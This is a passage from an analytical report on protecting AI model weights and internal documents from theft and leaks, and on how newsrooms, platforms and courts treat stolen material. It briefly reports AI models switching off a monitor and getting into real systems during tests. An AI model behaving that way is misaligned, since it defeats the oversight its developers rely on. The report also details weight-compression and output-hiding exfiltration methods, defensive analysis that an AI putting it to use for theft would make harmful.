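| SL2 | One professional working for several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, physical login keys, outside security tests | Moderate, in line with good industry practice |
| SL3 | Ten experienced criminals working for months, or an insider | $1 million | Access only through software that resists copying, approval by several people, monitoring of insiders | Noticeable limits on how staff work |
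| SL4 | A state operation with 100 people working for a year | $10 million | Isolated storage, output caps built into hardware, protection of weights while the model runs | Large losses of productivity and convenience |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the strongest states, with 1,000 people working for years | $1 billion | Storage on a completely separate network, eight independent layers of defence | Perhaps five years of development, probably with help from security agencies |

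Each level includes the measures below it. An attacker needs only one way in, so extra spending in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, guarding a server does not protect the weights if a researcher has left a second copy somewhere else.

Among RAND's security levels for model weights, SL3 matters most for preventing publication. Activists, extortionists and disgruntled insiders have the strongest reasons to publish stolen weights, and RAND designed SL3 to stop attackers of roughly their strength. SL4 and SL5 mainly guard against espionage by states, though a state intent on sabotage might also publish weights.

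The budgets may already be out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect training methods, reprinted them unchanged. But Hacktron spent under $3,000 on AI, not counting its researchers' time, for the campaign that reached OpenAI's main code repository. The researchers did not try to reach any weights. Still, a defence that would have stopped a small criminal group in 2024 may not stop one that has AI agents.

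RAND's security levels summarize the opinions of experts, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale, where the stakes are highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

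In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". Several groups have since started working toward it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of detailed requirements. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a building whose network links carry data in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and software that operators cannot freely change. These are designs, and no developer is known to have reached SL5.

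### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections, called ASL-3, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to make new weapons, or that could automate AI research. But it says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

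Anthropic's public plan is similarly cautious. The company hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but says it cannot guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. It aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it moved the target for its more experimental security research from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on the ordinary improvements first. It also doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, would be feasible within one or two years.

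Other developers have made comparable promises. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security between SL2 and SL4, depending on a model's abilities, and OpenAI's framework from the same year tied stronger security to more dangerous models.

Outsiders can compare these documents with earlier versions more easily than with what happens inside the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises only to make a good argument for safety and then judges its own argument. Anthropic's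 reasoning about competitors is plausible, but the change leaves outsiders with fewer fixed standards to hold it to.

Even a fixed standard can be hard to interpret. An earlier version of ASL-3 excluded "sophisticated" insiders, and critics and defenders of the company have disagreed about how many people at its partner companies count as sophisticated. Developers rent much of their hardware from cloud companies, whose staff can physically reach the machines. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) report in *CloakLM* that most models run without confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields data while a chip is using it, because it slows responses by 10 to 20 per cent. Even with the feature on, the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's memory. The researchers' defence scatters the weights around that memory so that anyone who copies it gets them out of order. It slows the model very little,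 but it fails if the attacker controls the software that runs the model.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. He thought commercial incentives might carry some companies to SL4 but not to SL5, which he guessed would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that did not. The talk is nearly three years old, and the incidents of 2026 do little to test his estimates because none involved a confirmed theft of weights.

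### How long a theft takes

Weights are unusually large files, which gives defenders an advantage. A developer can set an egress limit, a cap on how much data leaves a protected network in a given time. Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and that the limit is 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need

2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 days.

If the thief first compresses the weights 16 times, only 125 gigabytes remain, and the theft takes

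125 ÷ 100 = 1.25 days.

To make the compressed theft last 20 days, the developer would have to cut the limit to 6.25 gigabytes a day. A longer theft gives defenders more time to notice. If, for illustration, they had a 5 per cent chance of catching the thief each day, the thief would succeed 36 per cent of the time over 20 days and 94 per cent of the time over 1.25 days.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a thief could compress weights that far. Ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, so it shrinks the weights only about fourfold. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later. The researchers divided the weights into short groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a small shared table, so they had to store only the table and each group's position in it. They repeated this on the remaining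 errors up to four times. Then they rebuilt the model and trained it briefly on ordinary text.

They tried this on two small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba and measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Compression | Score before | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 times | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14 times | 56.5 | 54.9 |
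| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 times | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 5 times | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 times | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11 times | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The paper calls the second row sixteenfold compression, but going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about fourteenfold. The smaller model lost very little. At elevenfold compression, the larger model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, but the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, so the table can't show whether size or training made the difference. On the larger model, their method clearly beat an existing one only at the highest compression.

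The paper's headline figure of 100 times depends on a different kind of evidence. The researchers compressed the weights of a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, about 160 times while keeping them numerically close to the originals, but they did not run full tests on the result. The calculation with 1.25 days is therefore a plausible worst case. Nobody has publicly shown that it holds for a leading model, and a thief who wanted the model for hard scientific or hacking work might not tolerate much loss of quality.

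How tightly a developer can limit egress depends on what its servers send. By the paper's estimates, a typical user of a text chatbot receives about 30 kilobytes a day, so 100 gigabytes a day would serve more than 3 million people. If each user also received an image and half an hour of speech, the same allowance would serve about 3,300. This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the language model on servers that send only text and producing images and speech elsewhere.

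A limit works better still if software also checks that everything leaving the server looks like an ordinary answer, because the thief then has to hide the weights inside real answers. Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take for a model about the size of GPT-4, with the thief controlling 200,000 user accounts and hiding data in a tenth of their output. With text alone, the theft would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days if the weights were compressed by a factor of 32. Adding one image per user per day cuts these times to 118 days and less than 4 days, respectively. All the inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes the thief already controls the server. But the gap between text and images is so large that the advice to separate them holds even if the guesses are far off.

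The researchers also tested three defences built into the weights:

- Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.
- Regularly rearranging the weights, without changing what the model does, should stop a thief from fitting together pieces stolen on different days. The researchers found a way to undo this for one layer of a model, but rebuilding a whole model that way looked much harder.
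- A hidden watermark recording when and where a copy was in use survived a short round of further training, and adding it took a tenth of a second. The researchers did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

The watermark is the most promising of the three. It would help a developer confirm that leaked weights were its own and work out which server they came from, but it would not prevent a theft.

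### Controlling documents

An egress limit does almost nothing for documents, because a damaging memo is a smaller file than a photograph. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about training methods, which a person can pass on in a conversation. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about employees who take bribes, talk carelessly or leave for a rival. The experts also thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, wrongly set permissions and former employees. Like the levels for weights, these are informed opinions rather than measurements.

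The study's main recommendation is to give each person only the documents their work requires, which limits what a thief can get from one stolen account. Permissions also have to cover AI tools, because an assistant that can search everything may show an employee, or someone using that employee's login, files the employee shouldn't see. The drawback of limiting access is that fewer colleagues can notice a problem. Anthropic has accepted more exposure for one sensitive document by giving all full-time employees the unredacted version of its safety plan, which includes details of its protections that it keeps from the public. A single stolen employee account might be enough to get it.

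Contractors need narrower access than employees, with accounts that are limited to their assigned work and closed when it ends. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assignments. The Next Web reported that they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of confirming the problem, but it had learned of the problem from an outside tip. It is unclear whether these contractors were the people from the Discord group that got into Mythos through a contractor.

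A developer can also limit how long it keeps messages. Phil Jones's email about the "trick" was ten years old when it was stolen, and Kash Patel's emails were between seven and sixteen years old. A rule that deleted routine messages after a year would have removed both. It would have helped Macron's campaign much less, because its newest stolen email was less than two weeks old when it was published. Retention limits protect only against the theft of older messages, and the most damaging messages about a new model will probably be recent.

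Deletion also conflicts with safety work. SB 53 requires large developers to keep some records for five years, and an investigator may need old test records to find out when a fault began. A developer also needs its own originals to expose a forgery. In the invented example of the March evaluation, if the company had deleted the 24 run records, it could not have shown that 15 were faulty. Anthropic plans to build central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 to spot sabotage and theft, but those records would also be valuable to a thief.

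A sensible compromise is to sort records by purpose. Casual chat can expire automatically, while test results, objections to a release and the reasons for overruling them go into an archive on a separate system that few people can open. Staff would need a simple way to move conversations into the archive, and the rule would have to apply to everyone before any trouble starts. When Jones asked a colleague to delete emails, the request became part of the case against him. An AI developer that deleted safety complaints after a leak or during a lawsuit would look guilty and might be breaking the law.

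### Marked copies and false files

To help identify a thief or leaker afterwards, a developer can give each reader a slightly different copy of a document. If a memo has ten places where either of two phrasings would do, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough for every member of a large department to have their own. A published screenshot may contain enough of those places to narrow down whose copy it was.

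Giving each reader a slightly different copy of a memo can show which copy leaked, but not who leaked it, because a hacker may have used an innocent employee's account. Readers can find the differences by comparing copies, and a reporter who paraphrases the memo removes most of them. The technique also exposes whistleblowers as easily as spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce whistleblower protection at the second of their five levels and deliberately varied or false information, which they call "canary traps", only at the fourth. A developer that set canary traps before protecting whistleblowers would mostly be making it riskier for its staff to report problems.

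Marked copies also make forgeries harder to disprove. If hackers alter one version of a memo, the developer has to explain why several genuine versions exist. It would need to record a hash commitment for every version.

A planted false file can alert a developer to a possible intruder, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. The best decoys are dull and useless, such as a list of fake passwords that triggers a warning when someone tries one. RAND includes such traps in its security levels from SL3 up. I would never plant a false safety evaluation, because a thief might publish it and the developer would then have to persuade the public that its own alarming document was a decoy. Macron's campaign could tolerate confusion about which leaked files were real, but an AI developer whose real files are damaging could not.

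### Publishing the bad news first

Developers already publish system cards, which leave a thief with less to reveal. They can also describe their mistakes soon after fixing them and let outsiders examine what they have to keep secret.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone is not enough, because some details are rightly confidential and companies should not be "checking their own homework". They propose independent auditors who would read confidential records, interview staff and publish their conclusions, while the company's board received the full report. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises. They describe four levels of assurance and think current practice has at best reached the lowest. The two highest are not yet feasible. An auditor could help on the first day of a leak. In the invented example,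 if one had seen both the March draft and the April results, reporters would not have to take the company's word for what happened in between. Anthropic has moved some way towards this since April 2026 by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Developers could also publish internal dissent. A system card could state that an evaluator opposed releasing an earlier version, and give the objection and the company's answer. The evaluator would have to agree to the wording and could stay anonymous. A leaked message saying "I would not ship this" would then reveal little new. Staff might write blander objections if they expected to see them in print, so the company should summarise the dispute rather than publish the original messages. This proposal is untested.

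There is some evidence that candour helps. When Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed failures such as the missing filters on contractors' chats, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it left him with a "moderately positive" view. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but he would not have expected the company to admit them all. His view assumed that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. One blogger's reaction is weak evidence, and Representative Casar's follow-up letter about that year's incidents was less friendly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed several of those incidents, including three in which its models got into real computer systems during tests. A company that publishes bad news will face hard questions, but it can answer them with its records open and without an intruder choosing the order in which the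 facts come out.

One objection to publishing is that it shows attackers where the developer is weak. Anthropic redacts its own safety plan partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The objection holds for unfixed weaknesses and attack methods that still work. A developer should not publish the wording that gets past a safeguard, or announce that a monitor is off before switching it back on.

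The objection is much weaker against results. An attacker can do almost nothing with the fact that a model switched off a monitor in 6 of 1,000 tests. An old flaw doesn't help him either once the developer has fixed it everywhere. This is easy for a model on the developer's own servers but harder for software that customers install, as the Firefox attacks showed. For installed software, the developer should wait until most people have the update before disclosing the flaw.

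Some weaknesses cannot be fixed quickly, such as a model's ability to recognise tests or monitoring that covers only part of a company's work. Disclosing them helps attackers a little, but saying nothing leaves the public misinformed. I think the developer should usually disclose that such a weakness exists and withhold how to exploit it. Publishing in advance reduces what a leak can reveal, but the developer still needs security because thieves will want the details it withheld.

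### The first 72 hours

RAND's 2024 study deliberately left out planning for what to do after a theft. Past leaks suggest a timetable for the response, though no AI developer has tested it in a real hack-and-leak operation. The timetable starts when stolen material appears in public or the thief says it will.

| Hours | What the developer does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Puts one person in charge, moves the team to phones and accounts outside the company's network, and saves everything posted so far on an isolated computer | The intruder may still be reading staff chat, and the files may contain malware |
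| 2 to 6 | Confirms the intrusion by comparing a few posted files with the originals, stops automatic deletion, and copies logs and affected machines before repairing them | The files may come from an insider, a supplier, an old accident or a hoax |
| 6 to 12 | Works out from the logs what the intruder could reach, checks the systems that hold weights, calls the police and outside investigators, and shuts the intruder out | The posted files may be a small part of the stolen set |
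| 12 to 20 | Checks the posted files against its records, starting with those in the headlines | A random check would probably miss a few forgeries |
| 20 to 24 | Tells regulators, customers and the people named in the files | They should not learn of it from a reporter |
| 24 to 30 | Corrects forgeries that endanger people or accuse outsiders, and issues one factual statement | Later corrections reach fewer readers |
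| 30 to 72 | Checks the remaining files, prepares for further instalments and reports again at a time it has announced | The thief may have kept the worst material back |

If a file contains a person's home address, or an employee is already receiving threats, someone should call that person within minutes, ahead of the other steps. The law may also require the company to notify authorities sooner than the timetable does.

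In the sixth hour, a developer must decide whether to shut the intruder out. Doing so stops further copying, but it may also warn him before investigators have found all his ways in. They can easily miss one, as happened when the Democrats tried to remove the GRU from their systems in 2016. The developer should immediately cut any connection that might carry model weights, even if that might alert the intruder. With documents, it can take a few hours to look for other entry points first, because he has probably already taken what he wanted.

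OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 forum theft because it believed the hacker was a private individual, but a developer seldom knows who the hacker is on the first day. Calling the police early takes little effort, and it means someone outside the company will have examined the evidence if the theft becomes public.

The statement should cover what the company knows, what it does not know yet and when it will report again. In the March example, the company could confirm that the page is genuine, say that the model was unfinished and the test faulty, and point readers to the April results. If an auditor had seen the records, the company could name the auditor. It should not name a culprit on a hunch, and it should claim to have found "no evidence" of further theft only if its logs are complete enough that such theft would show up in them. Threatening reporters, as Sony's lawyer did,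 would only lead to more coverage.

Issuing a single statement makes the company less likely to contradict itself, but the company should not use it to silence the evaluator. She should be free to speak or stay quiet, and managers should promise not to punish her for either choice. A public hunt for the leaker in the first three days would frighten the staff whose accounts of events the company most needs.

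If the files are already front-page news, thirty hours is too long to wait, and the company can issue the statement on the first evening with only the parts it has confirmed. Macron's campaign did this within hours, but it had no damaging memo to explain.

### If the weights are out

Published weights change the order of work. Downloading begins at once, so checking headlines and arguing about context can wait.

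The developer should first compare the posted files with its own. An exact copy has the same fingerprint, which the developer can check in minutes once the files have downloaded. If the thief has compressed or altered the files, a watermark may still identify the model and the server it came from. Only the developer can make these comparisons quickly, as the numbat claim showed.

The developer should then send the fingerprints of the leaked files to model-sharing sites, cloud companies and search engines, and ask them to block those files. This will catch exact copies on cooperative sites but miss compressed or slightly altered versions. Torrents also have no central host to ask, as Meta found with LLaMA. Blocking is still worth doing because it makes the model harder to find in the first days, when few people have a copy and fewer know how to run it.

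If a model's weights leak, the developer should warn the people most exposed, including companies whose software the model is good at attacking, government agencies that watch for biological threats, and any customers whose private data went into training that version. The warning should describe what the model can do without the developer's filters. The developer should also warn its own safety team. Anyone with the weights can search privately for prompts that defeat the model's trained refusals, and many of those prompts will probably work on the version the developer still sells.

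Defenders then need a head start on attackers. If the model has already found flaws in other people's software, the developer should immediately send the unpublished ones to the maintainers and help them write fixes. It should also give trusted defenders free access to the same model, with the cybersecurity restrictions relaxed, so they can look for more flaws. WannaCry followed the Shadow Brokers' release by only four weeks, so the developer should choose these defenders and sign agreements with them before anything leaks.

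Confirming the theft in public is a harder decision. Every would-be user will then know the files are real, which might multiply the downloads of a doubtful posting like numbat. But if the developer stays silent, hospitals, banks and software companies won't know they face a stronger attacker. I would tell hosts, governments and the most exposed companies privately within the first few hours, and confirm publicly within a day. By then enough people will have run the model to know it is real, and staying silent would mainly keep that information from those who need to protect themselves.

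## What editors, platforms and courts do with stolen material

Once stolen files are public, the developer's response affects only part of what happens next. Editors decide whether to report what the files contain, platforms decide whether users can share them, and courts decide whether anyone must pay for publishing them.

### Newsroom rules after 2016

In 2016 American reporters treated the Russian leaks much as they had treated leaks since 1971, when Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. If a document was genuine and newsworthy, they published it. The *New York Times* later conceded that news organisations, itself included, had become a "de facto instrument of Russian intelligence".

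CNN (2019) asked large newsrooms how they would handle hacked material next time, and most reported no sweeping change. The Associated Press said it weighed news value against a document's origin and the possible motive for releasing it. BuzzFeed News told its staff to treat the hacker's intention as "a major part of the story". Todd Gitlin, a journalism professor at Columbia, wanted reporters to ignore hacked material unless they could tell readers who the hackers were. The media critic Erik Wemple replied that journalists who demanded pure motives from their sources would leave the public much less informed.

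Gitlin's rule would be hard to apply to a leak from an AI developer. France took eight years to blame the GRU publicly for the Macron hack, and a model may be obsolete within a year. Stating what is known about the source is much easier. A 2019 column in The Salt Lake Tribune suggested that Chris Wallace, before asking about one of Clinton's leaked remarks in a 2016 presidential debate he moderated, could have told viewers that Russian hackers had stolen the material and that he had been unable to verify it.

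Zacharia and Grotto (2020), in *The Media Must Prepare for Another Hack-and-Leak*, urged newsrooms to abandon the 1971 Pentagon Papers rule, treat a document's origin as an essential part of the story, and rehearse their response. They quoted guidance from Marty Baron, then editor of the *Washington Post*, that senior editors should meet before anyone published and that staff should not run a story just because a competitor had. A delay of a few hours gives reporters time to check the cryptographic signatures on emails and ask the target for its originals.

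### The rehearsal and the laptop

On 25 June 2020 the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, held a private discussion among journalists, lawyers and platform executives. In September it ran an exercise for editors and platforms to practise responding to an invented leak. In the scenario, which unfolded day by day from 5 October, a news outlet obtained documents about Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, and Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Facebook employees wrote most of the scenario, according to *Election Interference* (2024), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff.

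On 14 October the *New York Post* published a real story about Hunter Biden and Burisma, based on files from a laptop. Twitter blocked links to it, even in private messages. Facebook made the story 50 per cent less prominent in users' feeds for a week. One Facebook employee wrote that it was "pretty much exactly what we pregamed", but according to a message that morning, the company had nowhere near enough evidence of a foreign operation.

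The laptop was real, and the FBI had held it since late 2019. Two colleagues of an FBI analyst said the analyst told Twitter that day that it was real, before a bureau lawyer interrupted to say there would be no further comment. The committee's staff concluded that the FBI had deliberately prepared the companies to suppress a true story. Their documents show that the government had warned Facebook to expect a Russian leak about Burisma. The evidence of a deliberate plan is weaker, because an FBI official testified that the bureau never discusses open investigations, and warnings about Russian leaks were natural after 2016.

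Racket News' *Who Helped Overturn the "Pentagon Papers Principle"?* accused the journalists involved of privately agreeing to hold back true stories. Editors can reasonably discuss standards with one another, but the accusation was easy to believe because these discussions were off the record and included the platforms that later blocked a story.

The exercise seems to have led people to see a Russian hack where there was none. Even Zacharia and Grotto, who wanted reporters to establish a document's origin first, wrote a week later that the story had "all the hallmarks of a Russian influence operation". An exercise about a leak from an AI developer should therefore include versions in which the files come from an employee, a publishing mistake or a lost laptop.

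The block may also have helped the story spread. Zignal Labs, a company that tracks social media, found that shares of the article nearly doubled after Twitter began blocking it, though Trump's campaign was promoting it at the same time.

### The Vance dossier

Starting on 22 July 2024, someone calling himself "Robert" emailed Politico documents from Donald Trump's presidential campaign, including 271 pages on the weaknesses of JD Vance, whom Trump had just chosen as his running mate. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* received material too. Bauder (2024) reported in *Why The New York Times, Washington Post, and Politico won't print leaked* that Politico and the *Post* each found two people who confirmed the documents were genuine. All three newsrooms wrote about the apparent hack but withheld the files' details. Trump's campaign blamed Iran, and American intelligence agencies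 agreed on 19 August.

Politico's spokesman said the questions about where the documents came from "were more newsworthy than the material". The *Times* would not explain its decision. Jesse Eisinger of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, thought the outlets had "overlearned the lesson of 2016". Vance's old criticisms of Trump were public, but the dossier could have shown which of them worried the campaign most.

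On 26 September the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published the whole dossier in his newsletter, arguing that it was of "keen public interest in an election season" (Axios, *X suspends journalist who shared leaked Vance docs*, 2024). X (formerly Twitter) suspended him the same day. Axios reported that he had broken a rule on hacked material, but X objected that the file contained Vance's addresses and most of his Social Security number. Klippenstein replied that he had posted only a link and that anyone could buy the information, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. He could have avoided this dispute by redacting those details.

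Meta blocked links to the newsletter under its rules on hacked material and foreign interference. An FBI agent came to Klippenstein's home on 11 October, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2024). X had told him the ban was permanent but later restored his account. The dossier stayed on his site throughout.

A leaker needs only one willing publisher. If 20 outlets each had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, and decided independently, the chance that all of them refused would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The refusals still delayed the dossier's publication by two months, and meant that it appeared in a newsletter with far less reach than the *Times*. But its contents were rather dull, so the case cannot show whether editors could have contained a damaging document.

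### The charge of inconsistency

In 2016 the same newspapers had eagerly searched Clinton's campaign emails and covered details as minor as John Podesta's advice on risotto. Trump had encouraged that coverage, and in 2024 he benefited from their restraint. At a September 2024 panel described in the Ethics & Journalism Initiative's *Received Hacked Info?* (2024), two journalists pointed out that Sony, Clinton and Trump had been treated differently and asked for principles that would apply to everyone.

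Editors replied that WikiLeaks had already published the emails in 2016, so a newspaper that ignored them would have left the coverage to less careful outlets, whereas in 2024 only the newsrooms had the files. That difference was real, but it ended on 26 September, when anyone could download the dossier. The large newspapers still gave its contents little attention.

The other reply is that editors had learned from 2016. Kathleen Carroll, who ran the Associated Press at the time, said she was struck by how small many of the stories had been. Ben Smith, who ran BuzzFeed News, found it an "incredible irony" that Trump benefited from lessons learned at Clinton's expense. When editors improve a standard, they treat the next case differently from the last, which looks like favouritism unless they explain it. The panel agreed that newsrooms should explain decisions not to publish, but the *Times*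 refused to explain its own.

An editor with a stolen safety evaluation could ask, as Politico did, whether the contents matter more than the theft. Evidence that a developer had hidden a dangerous result would easily meet that test, but staff insults about a competitor would not. The editor should apply the same test to every company and publish the reasons for each decision.

### Platform rules in 2026

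Twitter reversed itself a day after blocking the *Post*. Wagner (2020), in *Twitter pulls back on key policy after N.Y. Post firestorm*, reported that the company would remove hacked content only if the hackers or people working with them shared it, and would label other posts containing it. Gizmodo's *No, Twitter Did Not Stop Blocking URLs and ‘Hacked Content’* found that enforcement remained selective. By September 2024 the policy's page was no longer available, according to a Verge article excerpted by Nieman Lab (2024). The main index of X's *Rules and policies* has no heading for hacked material, though a rule on private information could still cover some of it.

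Meta's rules are stricter. Nine days before the laptop story, Facebook had given itself the power to remove leaks that were part of a foreign government's operation against the 2020 US election, even without evidence of a hack. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked what would happen if a genuine whistleblower posted the same material. An employee answered that the company would remove it only if the leak was part of the foreign operation. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that the company should not have demoted the *Post* story.

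Meta's *Privacy Violations* policy now forbids content that the poster says, or someone confirms, came from a hacked source, whether or not the victim is a public figure. Meta may allow private information that news coverage has already made public. A separate provision lets Meta remove leaks by foreign governments, but only if they concern an election.

How Meta's rule applied to a leak from an AI developer would depend heavily on what the leaker said. Posts from an admitted hacker would break the rule immediately. Posts from a fake persona claiming to be a worried employee would probably be allowed until somebody confirmed a hack. The developer could confirm it, but would then also be confirming that the files were real. Once newspapers had covered the contents, Meta could let people post them anyway.

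### Hosts of code and models

Sites that store code and models mostly wait for a complaint before removing stolen material. Under American copyright law, a host avoids liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes a file after the owner sends a notice. The uploader can object, and the host must then restore the file within about two weeks unless the owner sues.

Meta used takedown notices after LLaMA leaked in 2023. GitHub removed llama-dl, a program that downloaded the weights but did not contain them, and the torrent it used stayed available. Meta's licence had more influence on people with reputations to protect. The academic team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users needed their own copy of LLaMA.

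In 2026, GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories after Anthropic sent a notice over the leaked Claude Code source. This was more than Anthropic intended, and it happened because the leaked copy was linked to many copies of Anthropic's own public repository. Anthropic called it an accident and withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 copies of it. By then, a programmer had used AI tools to rewrite the leaked program in another language. A rewrite is much harder to remove because copyright protects a program's text rather than what the program does.

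In both cases removal made casual downloading harder but did not make the material secret again.

A takedown notice also has the drawback of publicly confirming that a file is genuine, because the sender must state in good faith that the file infringes its copyright, and GitHub publishes the notices it receives. A notice about the numbat files would have done this. When Mistral's model miqu leaked, the company's chief executive suggested on the model's page that the uploader "might consider attribution" instead of demanding removal.

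### What a publisher risks in court

The leading American case arose from a 1993 phone call in which two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union discussed pay negotiations, and one of them talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. Someone secretly recorded the call, and the recording reached a radio host, Frederick Vopper, who played it on air. The officials sued him under laws against disclosing intercepted calls.

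In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three for a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had taken no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a public matter. Two of the six justices wanted a narrower rule and stressed the threat of violence made in the call. The court expressly left open whether the same protection would cover publishing trade secrets or purely private gossip.

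The Democratic National Committee tested that ruling when it sued Russia, WikiLeaks, Trump's campaign and others over the 2016 leaks. Judge John Koeltl dismissed the case in July 2019. He found that Russia was immune from such a suit and that the DNC had not shown that the other defendants took part in the theft. Although WikiLeaks had asked for the files, he held that journalists may request stolen documents and publish them. He also rejected the DNC's argument that WikiLeaks was liable because the DNC's campaign strategies were trade secrets.

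An AI developer would therefore probably lose a suit against a newspaper that published genuine staff messages about a dangerous model. That may be partly why Sony never carried out its lawyer's threats. The protection covers people who receive stolen material. A reporter who helped a hacker get past a password would lose it, and one who told an intruder which folder to copy next would risk losing it. Koeltl's decision came from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it.

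Trade secret and copyright claims give a developer more to work with, though each has a large gap.

| | Trade secret | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Valuable information that the owner has kept secret | The wording of a document or program |
| Whom the owner can pursue | The thief, and people who knowingly use or disclose the secret | Anyone who copies without permission or a defence such as fair use |
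| Quick removal by hosts | No comparable system, and US law largely shields hosts | Yes, through notices |
| Main gap | Protection ends once the information is widely known | Facts are free to report, and it is unsettled whether weights qualify |

In 2003 California's supreme court held that a judge could order someone to take down a genuine trade secret. The case concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocked films on DVD, which programmers had posted online. The court reached its decision partly because the code was technical and added little to public debate. The next year an appeal court refused the order because the code had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. Stolen weights could also spread widely enough to lose their secrecy, possibly within days.

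Copyright claims have occasionally succeeded against news publishers. In 1985 *The Nation* magazine lost in the Supreme Court after printing about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. However, Ford's publisher had sold the right to print extracts, and no such market exists for an evaluator's draft. A newspaper could report the draft's 12 per cent figure in any case, because copyright does not protect facts.

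### Weights and dangerous detail

Editors should treat weights differently from messages. Readers need to see at least part of a message to judge whether it says what the reporter claims. But a newspaper can report the theft of weights, the model's abilities and the developer's response without linking to the files, and a link would let more people run the model. Courts are also more likely to treat weights like the DVD decryption program in Universal City Studios v. Corley than like the taped phone call in Bartnicki v. Vopper.

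Reporters can check whether supposedly stolen weights are authentic without running the model. They can ask the developer to compare a file's fingerprint with that of its own copy, or ask an outside expert to examine a sample.

A stolen evaluation is harder to handle because it may mix news with dangerous instructions. An editor can report that a model helped a tester with a pathogen and that the company released the model anyway, while withholding the questions and answers. The risk in withholding material is that companies and governments may exaggerate danger to hide embarrassment. The Nixon administration's warnings that publishing the Pentagon Papers would harm national security proved greatly overstated. An editor should therefore ask the developer to identify the passages it considers dangerous, then have an independent specialist judge them.

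Courts have rarely had to decide whether to block publication of dangerous technical information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the American magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied largely on public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. An order against one publisher does little when others have the same material.

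Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that archives leaked data, gives some of its more sensitive collections only to journalists and researchers who apply. This approach would suit a large archive of an AI developer's evaluations better than an open download, though the group's staff would need to know enough biology to decide which files to hold back.

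## What governments can do

A government can look for the thief, warn other companies and prepare for a leak, but only if somebody tells it about the theft. OpenAI did not tell law enforcement when a hacker copied discussions from its staff forum in 2023. The AI laws that US states have passed since then would still not require it to report such a theft.

### Which thefts developers must report

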